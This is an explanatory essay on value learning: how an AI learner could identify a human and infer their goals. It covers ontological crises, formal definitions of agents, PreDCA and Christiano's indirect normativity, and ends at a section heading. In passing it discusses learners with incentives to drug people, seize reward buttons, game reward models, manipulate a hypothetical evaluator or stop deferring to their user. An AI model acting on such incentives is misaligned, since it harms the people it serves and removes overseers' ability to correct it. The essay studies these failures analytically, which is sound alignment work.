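Researchers who collect opinions online face the same problem on a large scale, since they see only what arrives through a web form. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) tried to measure how many of their participants were using a chatbot. In July and August 2025 they recruited 250 people in the United States through Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, two websites that pay people for small tasks. All had approval rates above 98% for earlier work. The participants answered questions about drones and privacy, including some open-ended ones, while the survey page recorded keystrokes, copying and pasting.

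Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who copied a passage of the survey and also pasted in text from elsewhere, with a minimum of ten words. They also flagged anyone who pasted something for every open question or admitted to using a chatbot.

| Survey | Participants | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, 5 minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, 10 minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, 5 minutes, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
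| Mechanical Turk, 5 minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk, 5 minutes, pasting disabled | 51 | At least 27.5%, estimated by inspecting each response |

Errors in the flagging are unlikely to explain such a large gap between the websites. The individual percentages are less certain, because Xu and Malkin could not check who had written each answer. Their method would miss someone who retyped a chatbot's answer, and could wrongly flag someone who drafted answers in another program. In the version that disabled pasting, 29.4% of participants still gave answers that were useless for other reasons, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation.

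The method also can't distinguish a person who had a chatbot tidy their grammar from one who had it invent an opinion. Xu and Malkin count both as use, because the researcher who receives the text can't tell them apart. The difference matters a great deal to a learner trying to find out what people want, because the opinion is the participant's own only in the first case. In the second, the participant just pasted the chatbot's text. Most real cases probably fall in between. Xu and Malkin cite interviews with 17 online participants who said they used chatbots to polish answers, but nobody knows how typical they are.

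When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged participants named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153. Flagged participants were also less likely to want drone operators to delete their data. Some of these differences may be between the users of two websites rather than between chatbots and people, because the percentages imply that 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk and 145 of the others from Prolific.

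One result suggests that a single participant's answers can come partly from a person and partly from a chatbot. Flagged participants got a multiple-choice comprehension question right 67.4% of the time, against 90.9% for the rest, although the leading chatbots answered it correctly when Xu and Malkin tested them. The researchers suspect that some people let a chatbot write the long answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without reading.

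On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants had closely related internet addresses, while nobody on Prolific did. Several of these "participants" may have been one person, the opposite of Ana and Ben sharing a terminal, or one group working together.

Researchers don't always remove machine-written answers when they find them. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who collect data through crowdsourcing. Of the 100 who had collected free text, 44 had noticed machine-written answers. Just over half of those 44 excluded the answers, but six kept them without any special treatment. The other 56 may have received none or failed to notice them. A learner that fitted a human model to a mix of human and machine answers would partly be inferring a chatbot's preferences.

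### Drunk, drugged or replaced

Even a learner that can identify Ana's body exactly needs a rule for which of her decisions to count. Suppose she orders a fourth glass of wine at a party and regrets it in the morning. Wentworth points out that people often drink to lose their inhibitions, so the sober Ana may have wanted the drunk Ana to make the decisions that evening. Ignoring whatever she decides while drunk could therefore go against what she wanted while sober. Her regret isn't decisive either, because it may be sincere but partly due to what her friends think of her, and she may do the same the following weekend.

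A similar question arose in the model of Alice and the doughnuts, which simply assumed that what she wanted when she set out was what counted. That assumption is harder to defend over longer periods. If Ana commits herself at 25 to something she no longer wants at 60, it isn't obvious whether a helper should serve her earlier or her later preferences.

So far the learner has only watched. Once it can act, it may have reason to change the person. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking it. A learner whose goal is to satisfy whatever Ana wants would have reason to give her the drug, because the drug is much easier to supply than a good life. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes the same incentive and explains that a ban on influencing Ana wouldn't work, because even asking her a question influences her. Tying the goal to what Ana wants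 today would remove the incentive, but it would also make the learner ignore every later change of mind, including those that came from learning something new.

A learner can also replace the person with something that only resembles them. In 2001, Bill Hibbard suggested training a program to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then building a system to produce as much of it as possible. Soares objects that such a system would mostly manufacture cheap animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw. Similarly, if a learner finds Ana with an image recogniser and obeys whatever it finds, it will obey a recording of Ana saying "yes, go ahead" just as it would obey Ana.

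Adding the recording to the training data as a counterexample would fix that case, but the programmers have to think of it first. Soares would like the system to detect when its examples leave a question open, and then ask the programmers. But in his own sketch, the system might spend a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about differences in elevation, and ask whether happy-looking figures need brains only after the programmers have lost interest.

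One part of the problem has a neat solution. An agent that tries to get high numbers from a reward button has a reason to seize the button. In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed that the agent should instead predict the outcome of each plan and score that outcome by its current standard. A plan to seize the button then scores badly, because nothing in the current standard favours a seized button. Demski and Garrabrant are impressed by how completely this removes the incentive, but someone still has to supply the standard. If the agent learns it from people, it must first identify them, and Demski and Garrabrant warn that an image recogniser that is only good on average could bring the original problem back.

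### When the learner's description of the world changes

Existing IRL programs avoid most of these difficulties because a programmer has already chosen the objects. A program that learns from driving might receive a car's position and speed ten times a second. It doesn't have to separate the driver from the car, because the driver's decisions cause most of the interesting variation in those numbers. If the programmer had recorded the engine's temperature instead, the same algorithm would have fitted a reward function to the cooling system. Ana's learner uses the states "healthy" and "wilted" only because someone typed them in.

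Without such choices, the question "What is this thing optimising?" has too many answers. Physicists can describe the motion of Ana's atoms as the solution to an optimisation problem, and evolutionary biologists can describe her body as a means of copying genes. Both descriptions are true of the matter we pointed at, although neither is what we meant.

A more capable learner would also build its own world model and revise it. Its reward function and its human model would then refer to objects in a world model that it no longer uses. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, named this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a world model contains. His example is an agent that aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new world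 model may not contain atoms.

De Blanc proposed translating the goal from the old model to the new one. Let U be the agent's utility function, which assigns a value to each state of the old model. The agent looks for a map φ that takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state s is then the average of U over φ(s).

To choose φ, the agent also looks for a map in the other direction. It translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back. The translated prediction should match the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold starting from the old model, and the two models should also predict the same observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch by its KL divergence and uses a program to search for the pair of maps with the smallest total divergence.

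He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares, then learns that it has five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. It matched the second square to the old second, the fourth to the old third, and the middle square to either of those two with a probability of about a half. So the right-hand end keeps its value of 1 and every other square gets 0, as most people would want.

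The result is clean, but the case is easy because the agent can see whether it is at an end both before and after its model changes. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. His search also settled on different answers in different runs, so someone would have to decide which to trust.

IRL would need this kind of translation for the person as well as for the goal. Ana may begin as a box in the learner's world model with the label "pursues a reward function". Soares says the label must still attach to the right thing when the learner comes to describe her as a changing mass of cells, and then as atoms and quantum fields. He gives the example of a system whose goal is to make diamond, which its programmers define by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The system then adopts a model whose basic objects are protons, neutrons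 and electrons. It finds no carbon atoms in the new model, so it has no preference between the outcomes it considers likely. Its behaviour now depends on the tiny probability it still gives to theories in which atoms are basic. A learner that lost track of Ana in this way might go on serving whatever matched the old label in a theory it considered almost certainly false.

More computing power alone doesn't solve this. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* poses the diamond problem for a program with unlimited computing power and a clean boundary between itself and the world, and still calls it very difficult. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report on getting an AI system to tell people what it knows, examines a series of training strategies and finds the same obstacle.

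Most changes in a world model are harmless, though. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong gives the example of a car painted a slightly different colour, which is obviously still a car. He thinks only extreme changes leave it really unclear what to do. Demski and Garrabrant offer another reason for hope, which is that everything people value seems to belong to high-level descriptions, with tables and chairs in them, so people kept their values when physicists replaced the low-level ones. Ana's fondness for her plant doesn't depend on what electrons turn out to be. But they would like to know what happens to values when the high-level description changes, and "person" is a high-level concept. If a machine could copy Ana exactly, for example, the learner couldn't tell from our ordinary use of her name which of the two to serve.

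A commenter on *a sketch of a value learning sovereign* doubted that the change of ontology deserves separate study. The commenter argued that any solution to Christiano's "easy" problem would handle it along the way, and that solving it first wouldn't help anyone infer goals. The first claim is plausible, because to work out what Ana would want if she understood the world better, a learner has to translate her concepts into a better description of the world. But Christiano's problem starts with a table of everything Ana would do, and someone has to locate Ana before they can write that table.

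### Whether common sense is enough

A sensible adult can handle all of these cases easily, or at least see what is wrong. Rohin Shah based his reply to *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* on this. He argued that developers will build systems with common sense because most useful tasks require it, and that common sense already deals with most or all of the difficulties on Wentworth's list. Toddlers take things too literally and then learn not to, and he saw no obvious reason why a machine couldn't do the same. Common sense also improves predictions. If someone says a restaurant gave them a million packets of hot sauce, a listener will guess the real number better by not taking this literally. Shah thought two problems would remain: getting the system to use its common sense when it interprets instructions, and making sure it isn't deceiving anyone.

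Wentworth replied with the example of the cat. A system may correctly identify a cat as the source of some random letters. But if its objective refers to the keyboard, this knowledge gives it no reason to put more weight on Ana's typing than on the cat's. He suspected that the parts of common sense any capable system would learn are not the parts that would make it put weight on the right input.

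Shah agreed about a system with that objective. He hoped to avoid building one by training a system on instructions together with the actions that people approved of. Wentworth replied that the rule that best predicts those approvals is a detailed simulation of a person at a keyboard, with all the faults of the original arrangement. Shah thought that no system would learn this in practice, because predicting what a person wants takes far less computation than simulating the whole room. He called this an empirical forecast and said that it would not hold for systems of unlimited ability, which Wentworth accepted.

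They still disagree about whether training will produce the rule "do what Ana wants" or the rule "do what the record will show that Ana approved of". The rules differ only on entries that don't come from Ana, or that don't express what she wants. Suppose the cat makes 1% of the entries, and these follow a pattern because it always walks from left to right. A system that follows Ana's wants can be right about the other 99%. A system that has also learned the cat's habits will do slightly better, so selection for accuracy favours it if the extra 1% is worth the extra complexity. Shah is betting that it usually isn't. This seems reasonable for a cat, but less so for errors that are common and easy to predict, such as raters approving of answers that flatter them.

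Shah expected common sense to come from training. Wentworth wanted a mathematical framework for our intuitions about people and values, like the one information theory provides for information. Formal criteria for picking out an agent in a world model are one attempt at such a framework, while defining a person by pointing at a physical record is an attempt to do without one.

Today's language models provide some evidence for Shah's view. Developers train them in roughly the way he described, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, says that training reward models on people's judgements is closely related to IRL. After their survey, Xu and Malkin tested AI agents from Claude, Gemini and Perplexity that can operate a web browser. The agents' behaviour varied, but they often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people. An agent that does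 this can tell a person's answer from its own, at least in an ordinary case, and sometimes acts on the difference.

The same study shows that a model's response depends heavily on what someone asks it to do. Participants who apparently pasted the survey questions into a chatbot got back first-person opinions, including a wish to have dinner with Leonardo da Vinci. Those chatbots may well have been able to tell that the survey was meant for a human, but their users had asked for an answer. Human common sense was not fully reliable either. When two researchers judged the answers by eye, they passed 11 participants whom the other method had flagged and suspected 6 whom it hadn't.

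Wentworth's point applies most directly to the reward model. During its training, a comparison has the same effect on the scores whether the annotator thought about it, clicked at random or asked a chatbot. The finished language model might explain clearly why the last two shouldn't count, but the standard procedure doesn't include asking it. In a 2024 comment that Simon Willison quoted, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the reward model a proxy for what looks good to people, and said that a language model soon learns to game it if the training goes on too long. The system then learns what the record rewards at the expense of what people wanted, though this is one practitioner's account of older models.

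Chat models also rely on the software around them to identify the human. That software puts a marker meaning "written by the user" in front of whatever arrives through the text box. If a cat walks across Ana's keyboard and steps on the return key, the model may guess that a cat did it, but the text is still marked as the user's.

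## Definitions that pick out a human as an agent in a world model

A learner without labels could search its world model for something that behaves like an agent, then check whether that agent is Ana. It would need a definition of "agent" that a program can apply.

Most attempts at a definition start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The physical stance instead uses the laws of physics and the thing's physical makeup. Roughly, something is an agent if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well. A neighbour who knows that Ana wants a healthy plant can predict that she will water it tomorrow without knowing anything about her neurons. The physical stance works better for a thrown stone, because a wish to reach the ground wouldn't explain its parabolic path.

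### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare two kinds of explanation for what a system does. A *device* follows a rule that goes straight from what it perceives to how it acts. An *agent* has a goal and takes the best actions for reaching it, apart from some random errors. If the two kinds start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

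P(agent | actions) = A / (A + D)

where A is the average probability of the observed actions over all the agents under consideration, and D is the same average over all the devices. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it's too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

They tested this on an object moving around a grid with walls and four balloons. Each possible agent wanted to reach one of the balloons. The possible devices reacted only to their own last move and to whatever was in the next square, which still allows hundreds of trillions of different rules.

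| Path of the object | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent, by about 98,000 to 1 |
| In circles for 25 steps | Device, by hundreds of millions to 1 |
| Along the walls | Device, by at least tens of millions to 1 |
| At random for 100 steps | Device, by about 12 to 1 |

The verdicts look right, and the second is reassuring for finding humans this way, since the object was classified as an agent even though it wandered a good deal. The wall-follower is less clear. Orseau and colleagues admit that it could be said to want to avoid walls, but their list of goals didn't include that one, so the calculation only shows that it wasn't heading for a balloon.

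A longer list of devices creates a different problem. Under a universal prior, the devices include every computable rule, and one of those rules is "work out the best way to reach the balloon and do that". The device explanation can then never be much worse than the agent explanation, because it needs only a few extra bits to describe the planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for the time they take to compute, since planning is slow. They also propose doubling the penalty for the length of an agent's goal, because agents aren't penalised for planning time and almost everything might otherwise look like an agent. These adjustments are reasonable, but they show how much the classification of borderline cases depends on the choice of penalties.

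The method also assumes "a clearly identified system" with known inputs and outputs, so somebody must already have separated Ana from her kitchen. A learner could try many boundaries and test each one, but the scores would be hard to compare, because drawing the boundary around Ana's arm gives the learner different actions to explain than drawing it around all of Ana.

### Changing what actions do

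In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm fits this definition because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. They argue that a definition based only on what a system actually does may mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, since it is perfectly suited to stopping the water. Their definition excludes the rock because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

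Their main example is a mouse standing in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times in four, choosing right succeeds only 30% of the time. A mouse that has had time to learn this will choose left, and this change of policy is the evidence that it is an agent.

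We can use a similar test to find out what the agent wants. Suppose we want to know whether Ana waters her plant to make the soil damp or to keep the plant healthy. We could give her a pot that lets the water run straight through, tell her about it, and see whether she changes her watering. We could then repeat the test with a plastic plant, whose health doesn't depend on the soil. If she reacted to the leaky pot the first time but not the second, she wanted damp soil only for the sake of the plant. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that runs tests like these on every pair of variables. It labels the variables that adapt in this way as decisions, and the variables that the agent cares about for their own sake as goals.

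This definition handles reflexes well. The pilot who hits back without thinking would do so even if told it wouldn't help, so the blow doesn't count as a decision. The definition also separates Ana from a sprinkler on a timer, which would keep watering even if the plant were plastic.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds all the decisions and goals and no false ones, under five assumptions. The hardest to accept when the agents are people is that every agent responds optimally to every change. With weaker assumptions, the algorithm still finds the decisions but may also report false ones. It also requires a list of variables, a way to measure and change each one, and a way to make sure the agent knows about the changes. Their examples are systems whose structure they already know, so the examples illustrate the definition but don't test whether it could find a person in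 a video. A learner that only watches Ana also can't make changes such as swapping her plant for a plastic one. It would have to predict her reaction from its world model, which would then need to be right about situations she has never been in.

### Finding a person among running programs

Orseau and colleagues start from a system's inputs and outputs, and Kenton and colleagues start from a list of variables. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan (2022) interviewed Kosoy, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She wants a learner to manage without either starting point. Her framework, developed with Alexander Appel, builds on infra-Bayesianism, a version of Bayesian reasoning in which an agent uses sets of probability distributions and plans for the worst one in the set.

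An ordinary ideal learner's world model needs the laws of physics and a *bridge rule*, which translates the physical state of the world into, say, the pixels of the learner's camera. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, object that this gives the learner a privileged place in its own picture of the world. If somebody throws a towel over the camera, every pixel goes black. This event is complicated to describe in terms of physics but very simple to describe in terms of pixels, so the learner has to take seriously the hypothesis that the laws of nature change whenever the pixels go black.

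Their learner instead describes the world from outside and infers which programs the world is running. A program is running if the physical world would have been different had the program's output been different. For example, if 17 × 24 were 409 instead of 408, the display on Ana's calculator would show 409, so the world is running that multiplication. The teapot next to the calculator would look the same, so it provides no evidence that anything is computing 17 × 24.

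The step that works this out, called the bridge transform, can also handle uncertainty. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 1 and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 0. The two predictions overlap by 0.2 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", a total of 0.3, so the learner can conclude that the program has at most a 0.3 probability of not running.

In this framework, Ana is a program that takes what she perceives and returns what she does. The world is running this program because the plant would have wilted if the program had returned "leave it" every morning. This definition doesn't mention her atoms, and Kosoy and Appel hope to avoid ontological crises by also defining values in terms of programs. A learner could replace its theory of physics and still check whether Ana's program was running.

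The framework's learner can be sure that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the world might always reveal some small detail that depends on it. Kosoy and Appel therefore require that running more programs never makes an outcome worse. For a selfish agent, this means that death is the worst possible outcome and that extra copies can never do harm. They find this strange, since people can imagine worlds worse than nothing. It is a serious problem for learning Ana's values, because the framework can't represent her view if she thinks that a life of constant pain is worse than no life. They prove their results only for finite cases, and had not yet proved that their learner would learn well.

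### Ten turns in a maze

Most running programs aren't people, so the learner needs a score for how goal-directed each one is. Kosoy's score compares the program with chance:

g = −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well at the goal)

The learner then subtracts K, the number of bits it takes to describe the goal.

Suppose someone walks through a maze and makes ten left-or-right turns, all correct for reaching the café. A random walker would do this with probability 1/1,024, so g is 10 bits. If "reach the café" takes 3 bits to describe, its score is 10 − 3 = 7. The walker also perfectly achieves the goal "make exactly these ten turns", but that goal takes 10 bits to describe, one for each turn, so its score is 0. This second goal is like the reward function that gives Ana 1 for whatever she does, and here the preference for simplicity does count against it.

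The score allows for mistakes. If the café goal gives a point for each correct turn, a walker who gets nine right has a g of about 6.5 bits, because 11 of the 1,024 possible walks do at least as well. That leaves 3.5 bits. Eight correct turns leave 1.2 bits, and seven leave a negative number. A walker who gets every turn wrong has a g of 0 for this goal and 10 bits for the goal of avoiding the café, so the score can't describe a perverse chooser. It builds in the assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want, the kind of normative assumption that Mindermann and Armstrong said a learner would need.

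On a longer walk, favouring simple goals may no longer stop the learner from treating mistakes as intended. Suppose the walker makes 1,000 turns, 900 of them correct, and a 50-bit program describes the walker's behaviour exactly, mistakes included. For "reach the café", g is about 535 bits, which leaves 532 after subtracting the length of the goal's description. The goal "do whatever this program does" takes about 50 bits to describe and has a g of 1,000, which leaves 950, so the learner would conclude that the walker wanted to make the mistakes.

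Kosoy and Appel partly address this in their version by suggesting that the random policies should favour short programs. A random policy then has about a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of being the walker's own 50-bit program, so no goal can have a g above about 50 bits. Copying the program uses up all 50 bits. But if a 10-bit program finds the café without mistakes, the walker's g for reaching the café is at most about 10 bits, however long the walk. People often pursue simple goals in complicated and imperfect ways, so they might score quite poorly.

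### Singling out the user

Even a perfect score would find many agents, and a household robot should serve Ana rather than all of them. Kosoy's proposal for this is PreDCA, which stands for precursor detection, classification and assistance. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) renames it "Physicalist Superimitation" and describes it as a hypothesised protocol. It has three stages:

1. The AI looks for its *precursors*, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by behaving differently. Ana is one, because she could have left the robot in its box. Her cat is another if it could have chewed through the power cable, and so are any distant aliens who could have invaded Earth in time.
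2. It works out which precursor is the user. The user sees the AI's outputs almost at once and can quickly influence what it observes, so the AI looks for the agent with the tightest causal loop. A rough scientific model of humans would help to exclude the cat.
3. It infers the utility function of the user's program as it was before anyone switched on the AI, and acts on that.

The third stage removes the incentive to drug Ana. The usual drawback is that her later changes of mind count only if her earlier self would have wanted them to. The AI also can't create a more convenient user, since an agent that exists only because of the AI isn't a precursor. But the AI has to reconstruct Ana's past well enough to know what program she was.

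Kosoy acknowledged gaps in the other stages. If the AI is certain that Ana switched it on, supposing that she hadn't contradicts its beliefs, and the framework doesn't define what follows from a contradiction. Kosoy suggested using a vaguer hypothesis that leaves Ana's choice open. Kosoy had no concrete plan for the classifier that recognises humans, which would need knowledge from outside computer science. And once the AI was confident that it had found the right person and inferred the right values, it would have no reason to keep deferring to that person.

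*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a proposal by three participants in a 2022 training programme for alignment researchers, is based on PreDCA but drops most of the mathematics. It assumes an AI that learns a world model by predicting its observations and then searches for actions that score well under a utility function. A component called the "Agentometer" and a program that recognises the operator together estimate the operator's policy. A "Utiliscope" then uses Kosoy's score to turn these estimates into probabilities for the operator's utility function.

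The participants built a small working example with only a few possible goals, policies and environments, and they fixed the agent's boundary in advance. The example therefore tested the scoring but not how to locate the agent. They say it is unclear, even in principle, how to identify all the programs inside a world model that is a neural network. Two of them came to better understand why Kosoy wanted the bridge transform, which solves this problem in theory.

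One reader questioned the need for such precise mathematics, suggesting that a tool for finding agents in a world model could show which one becomes active when the AI talks to its operator. This is a sensible shortcut when the AI is in a quiet room with one person, but other agents may become active too, such as the operator's café, their employer, or their idea of what their mother would say.

### Firms, evolution, parts of a brain and other people

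Suppose Ana runs a café. The café raises its prices when coffee beans get more expensive, so it is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, like the firm in their example. An order for beans is both Ana's action and the café's. Profit is probably much simpler to describe than everything Ana cares about, so a search for the highest score might find the café and treat Ana as one of its parts. PreDCA doesn't obviously prevent this. The café is a precursor because it bought the robot. It also deals with the robot through Ana, so its causal loop is about as tight as hers. The learner would need the missing classifier to distinguish Ana from the café.

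Evolution is even harder to exclude. Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the heater started to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They take this to show that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. Ana's liking for sugar works the same way. She still likes sweet things after learning that a sweetener contains no energy, but evolution would adapt over many generations. A learner that includes the process that created her will find an agent whose goal is reproduction. *Finding Goals in the World Model* lists evolution, chess programs and thermometers among the things that might score higher than a human and have simpler goals.

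The definitions can also pick out parts of Ana as agents. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common design for learning systems in which a critic estimates how good each action would be and an actor picks the action with the highest estimate. Their algorithm identifies two agents in this system. The actor's goal is a high estimate and the critic's is an accurate one, and neither has the reward itself as its goal. With a coarser list of variables, the same system is a single agent whose goal is the reward. They accept both descriptions as correct. If Ana's brain works like this, a learner that models it in too much detail will find one part whose goal is accurate predictions about coffee and another whose goal is favourable predictions, without finding any agent that wants coffee.

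All of these methods will find Ben as readily as they find Ana, and some may merge the two. Orseau and colleagues allow an agent to switch goals, with each switch slightly lowering the probability. This accommodates a person who changes their mind, but it also allows the method to mistake the terminal that Ana and Ben share for a single agent.

A search for competent agents may also miss people who can't do much. If Ana were seriously ill and achieved little of what she wanted, her score would fall when she most needed a helper to identify her.

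### Guessing the goal to find the agent

This seems circular. A learner has to know which actions are Ana's before it can work out her goals, but Orseau's and Kosoy's methods both decide whether a system is an agent by trying out goals on it.

A program can solve for both unknowns together, so this circularity isn't a logical fault. Orseau and colleagues average over all the goals on their list, so they needn't know the right one beforehand. Kosoy's learner can score every combination of program and goal and keep the best. Kenton and colleagues avoid the circularity more directly, because their tests identify the agent and its goal without a list of candidate goals. The tests still require the right variables.

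In practice, a mistake about one unknown can cause a mistake about the other. In one of Orseau and colleagues' tests, the object set off towards one balloon and then turned back for another. When their model allowed agents to switch goals, the odds were hundreds of trillions to 1 that the object was an agent. When it didn't, the odds for the same path were about a trillion to 1 that the object was a device. A wrong human model could therefore stop the learner from finding Ana.

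*Finding Goals in the World Model* raises a related worry. The method should treat Ana's irrational choices as evidence of a lower g rather than of strange additions to her goals. But people may be so bad at pursuing the goals they would endorse that some simpler goal fits their behaviour better, and the learner would then adopt a goal whose best outcome Ana would reject. The participants thought a good approximation was more likely, and regarded this as a question for experiments.

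### Whether goals depend on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, any such measure only shows how well a formal model fits a system. They mainly criticise a measure by MacDermott and others, which rates a system as more goal-directed the better we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it is optimising a particular goal.

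Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections concern special cases. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse moving at random can't be distinguished from one trying to find cheese. They say such problems are easy to fix, and note that MacDermott and others had already proved that a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect.

Their point about detail is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might not still want the cheese if it had to wait until tomorrow to eat it. We can always add another condition to a goal, and the mouse's behaviour so far may fit both versions. If a helper considers replacing Ana's plant, it matters whether she wants a healthy plant or wants *this* plant to be healthy.

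They also object that these measures usually assume that an agent acts alone. When two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This growth is a good reason to doubt that anyone could run the full calculation on a busy household, but it doesn't show that there is no right answer.

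Orseau and colleagues already accepted most of this conclusion in 2018. They call their definition relative, and their probability of agency explicitly depends on the observer's background knowledge. Kenton and colleagues' tests could settle some of the questions about detail. For example, we can swap the cheese for another piece, or delay it by a day, and see what the mouse does. But we can't try every condition, and the answers still depend on which variables we choose to test.

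Kosoy's score also depends on the observer, because the length of a goal depends on the language used to describe it. If "reach the café" takes 9 bits instead of 3, the ten correct turns give a score of 1 instead of 7. On a long enough record, a difference of 6 bits hardly matters, and Ana will score higher as an agent than her kettle in any sensible language, but the score may well not settle whether the agent buying the beans is Ana or her café.

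## Defining a human evaluator by a physical process

A learner needs a theory of agents to decide whether Ana or her café is the agent buying the beans. A rival approach tries to avoid both that theory and a human model. Someone records enough physical facts about Ana to identify her, defines a process that would respond as she would, and lets its answers determine what is good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general strategy *indirect normativity*. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

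In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) offered what he believed was the first precise goal that was "not terrible", in that pursuing it without restrictions wouldn't obviously end badly. He doesn't think it adequately solves the problem of controlling AI. When he presented it for discussion that year, he told readers that they wouldn't want to run an AI with these values, but that a precise definition would at least let people make precise objections.

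### From a recording to a goal

Suppose researchers want Ana to be the evaluator. They first collect physical data about her. They might scan her brain while she uses a terminal in a closed room, and record everything that appears on the screen and everything she types.

They then use the universal prior, with its preference for shorter programs, to turn the recording into a definition of Ana. Take every program that receives what appears on the screen and returns what she types and what the scanner measures. Discard the programs that don't reproduce the recording D, and give each remaining program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits. The probability that the defined Ana responds to a new message x with y is

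P(y | x, D) = (weight of the remaining programs that answer x with y) / (weight of all the remaining programs)

If only three programs reproduce the recording, with lengths of 20, 22 and 25 bits, their weights relative to the shortest are 1, 1/4 and 1/32. If the new message offers Ana a drink, and the two shorter programs answer "coffee" and the longest "tea", the defined Ana asks for tea with a probability of about 2.4%. The hope is that after a long and detailed recording, nearly all the weight belongs to programs that respond as the real Ana would, even to messages she never received. The formula contains no term for what she wants or how well she chooses, and a good program makes the same mistakes she would.

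In a hypothetical setting, the defined Ana sits at a computer with unlimited speed and memory, types in programs and reads the results. This computer is easy to define, either with the existing mathematics of an ideal computer or with an exact specification of the programming language Python with no limit on memory. Ana can take as long as she likes, and can use the computer to simulate colleagues to work with. She eventually outputs a number, and the AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible.

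It makes sense to ask an AI to raise a number that a mathematical definition has already fixed, because the hypothetical Ana can use her computer to simulate our world, with the AI in it, and choose the number according to what she finds. If she outputs 1 when the AI looks after the real Ana and 0 when it doesn't, an AI that understands this will look after the real Ana.

The AI doesn't have to run the whole process to understand it. A mathematician knows that the 10¹⁰⁰th prime number is odd without knowing which number it is. Similarly, an AI might work out that Ana would give a low number to a world full of torture without simulating any of her thoughts. This was the reply to a reader who objected that handing the problem to imaginary people on imaginary hardware was superficial. The reply holds if reasoning about Ana is enough, but another participant pointed out that it might not be.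 If the AI has to calculate her answer, it will have a motive to turn as much of the world as it can into computers. Until it knows what she would say, its goal gives it no guidance about whom it may harm in the process.

### A person alone with an unlimited computer

Christiano illustrated the idea with someone who thinks for a hundred years. One reader imagined being kidnapped and put in a box for life to answer a moral question. The prisoner might grow resentful, become mentally ill after the first ten years, and give the wrong answer out of spite. An accurate simulation of the prisoner would then do the same.

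Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power would probably start by creating an extremely pleasant place to work, and then a community to share it. The reader still worried that Ana might, for instance, begin by simulating an attractive companion and put off the question forever, or that small early decisions about her surroundings could lead her to very different conclusions later. Another participant thought the community was the harder part, because Ana would have to recreate other people from scratch, organise them so that they worked well, and keep both their values and her own from drifting in the meantime.

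Ana would also soon realise that she was hypothetical, since nobody has a computer like that. Christiano expected that learning this about himself would change his views about how much hypothetical people matter. Another worry was that people's real values may be largely selfish. If so, Ana and her colleagues might direct the AI to benefit them instead of the people outside.

Ana could also fail by starting a program that never finishes, because she would then never output a number. A time limit of a million years on each program would prevent this, but Christiano ultimately wanted her to be able to run calculations of any length.

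Another risk is that an AI that foresees she will simulate it could choose its behaviour to influence her, perhaps steering her towards a standard that is easy to meet. One participant suggested that the people in the hypothetical should not simulate the AI until they know how to do so safely.

Most of these objections concern one person in one setting, so a better choice of person or setting might answer them. Researchers could choose someone patient, record several people, or define the colleagues in advance. They couldn't test the result, though. They could watch volunteers in a comfortable laboratory for a few months, but the goal depends on what someone would conclude after centuries with resources that don't exist.

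### Whether a machine could work out the answers

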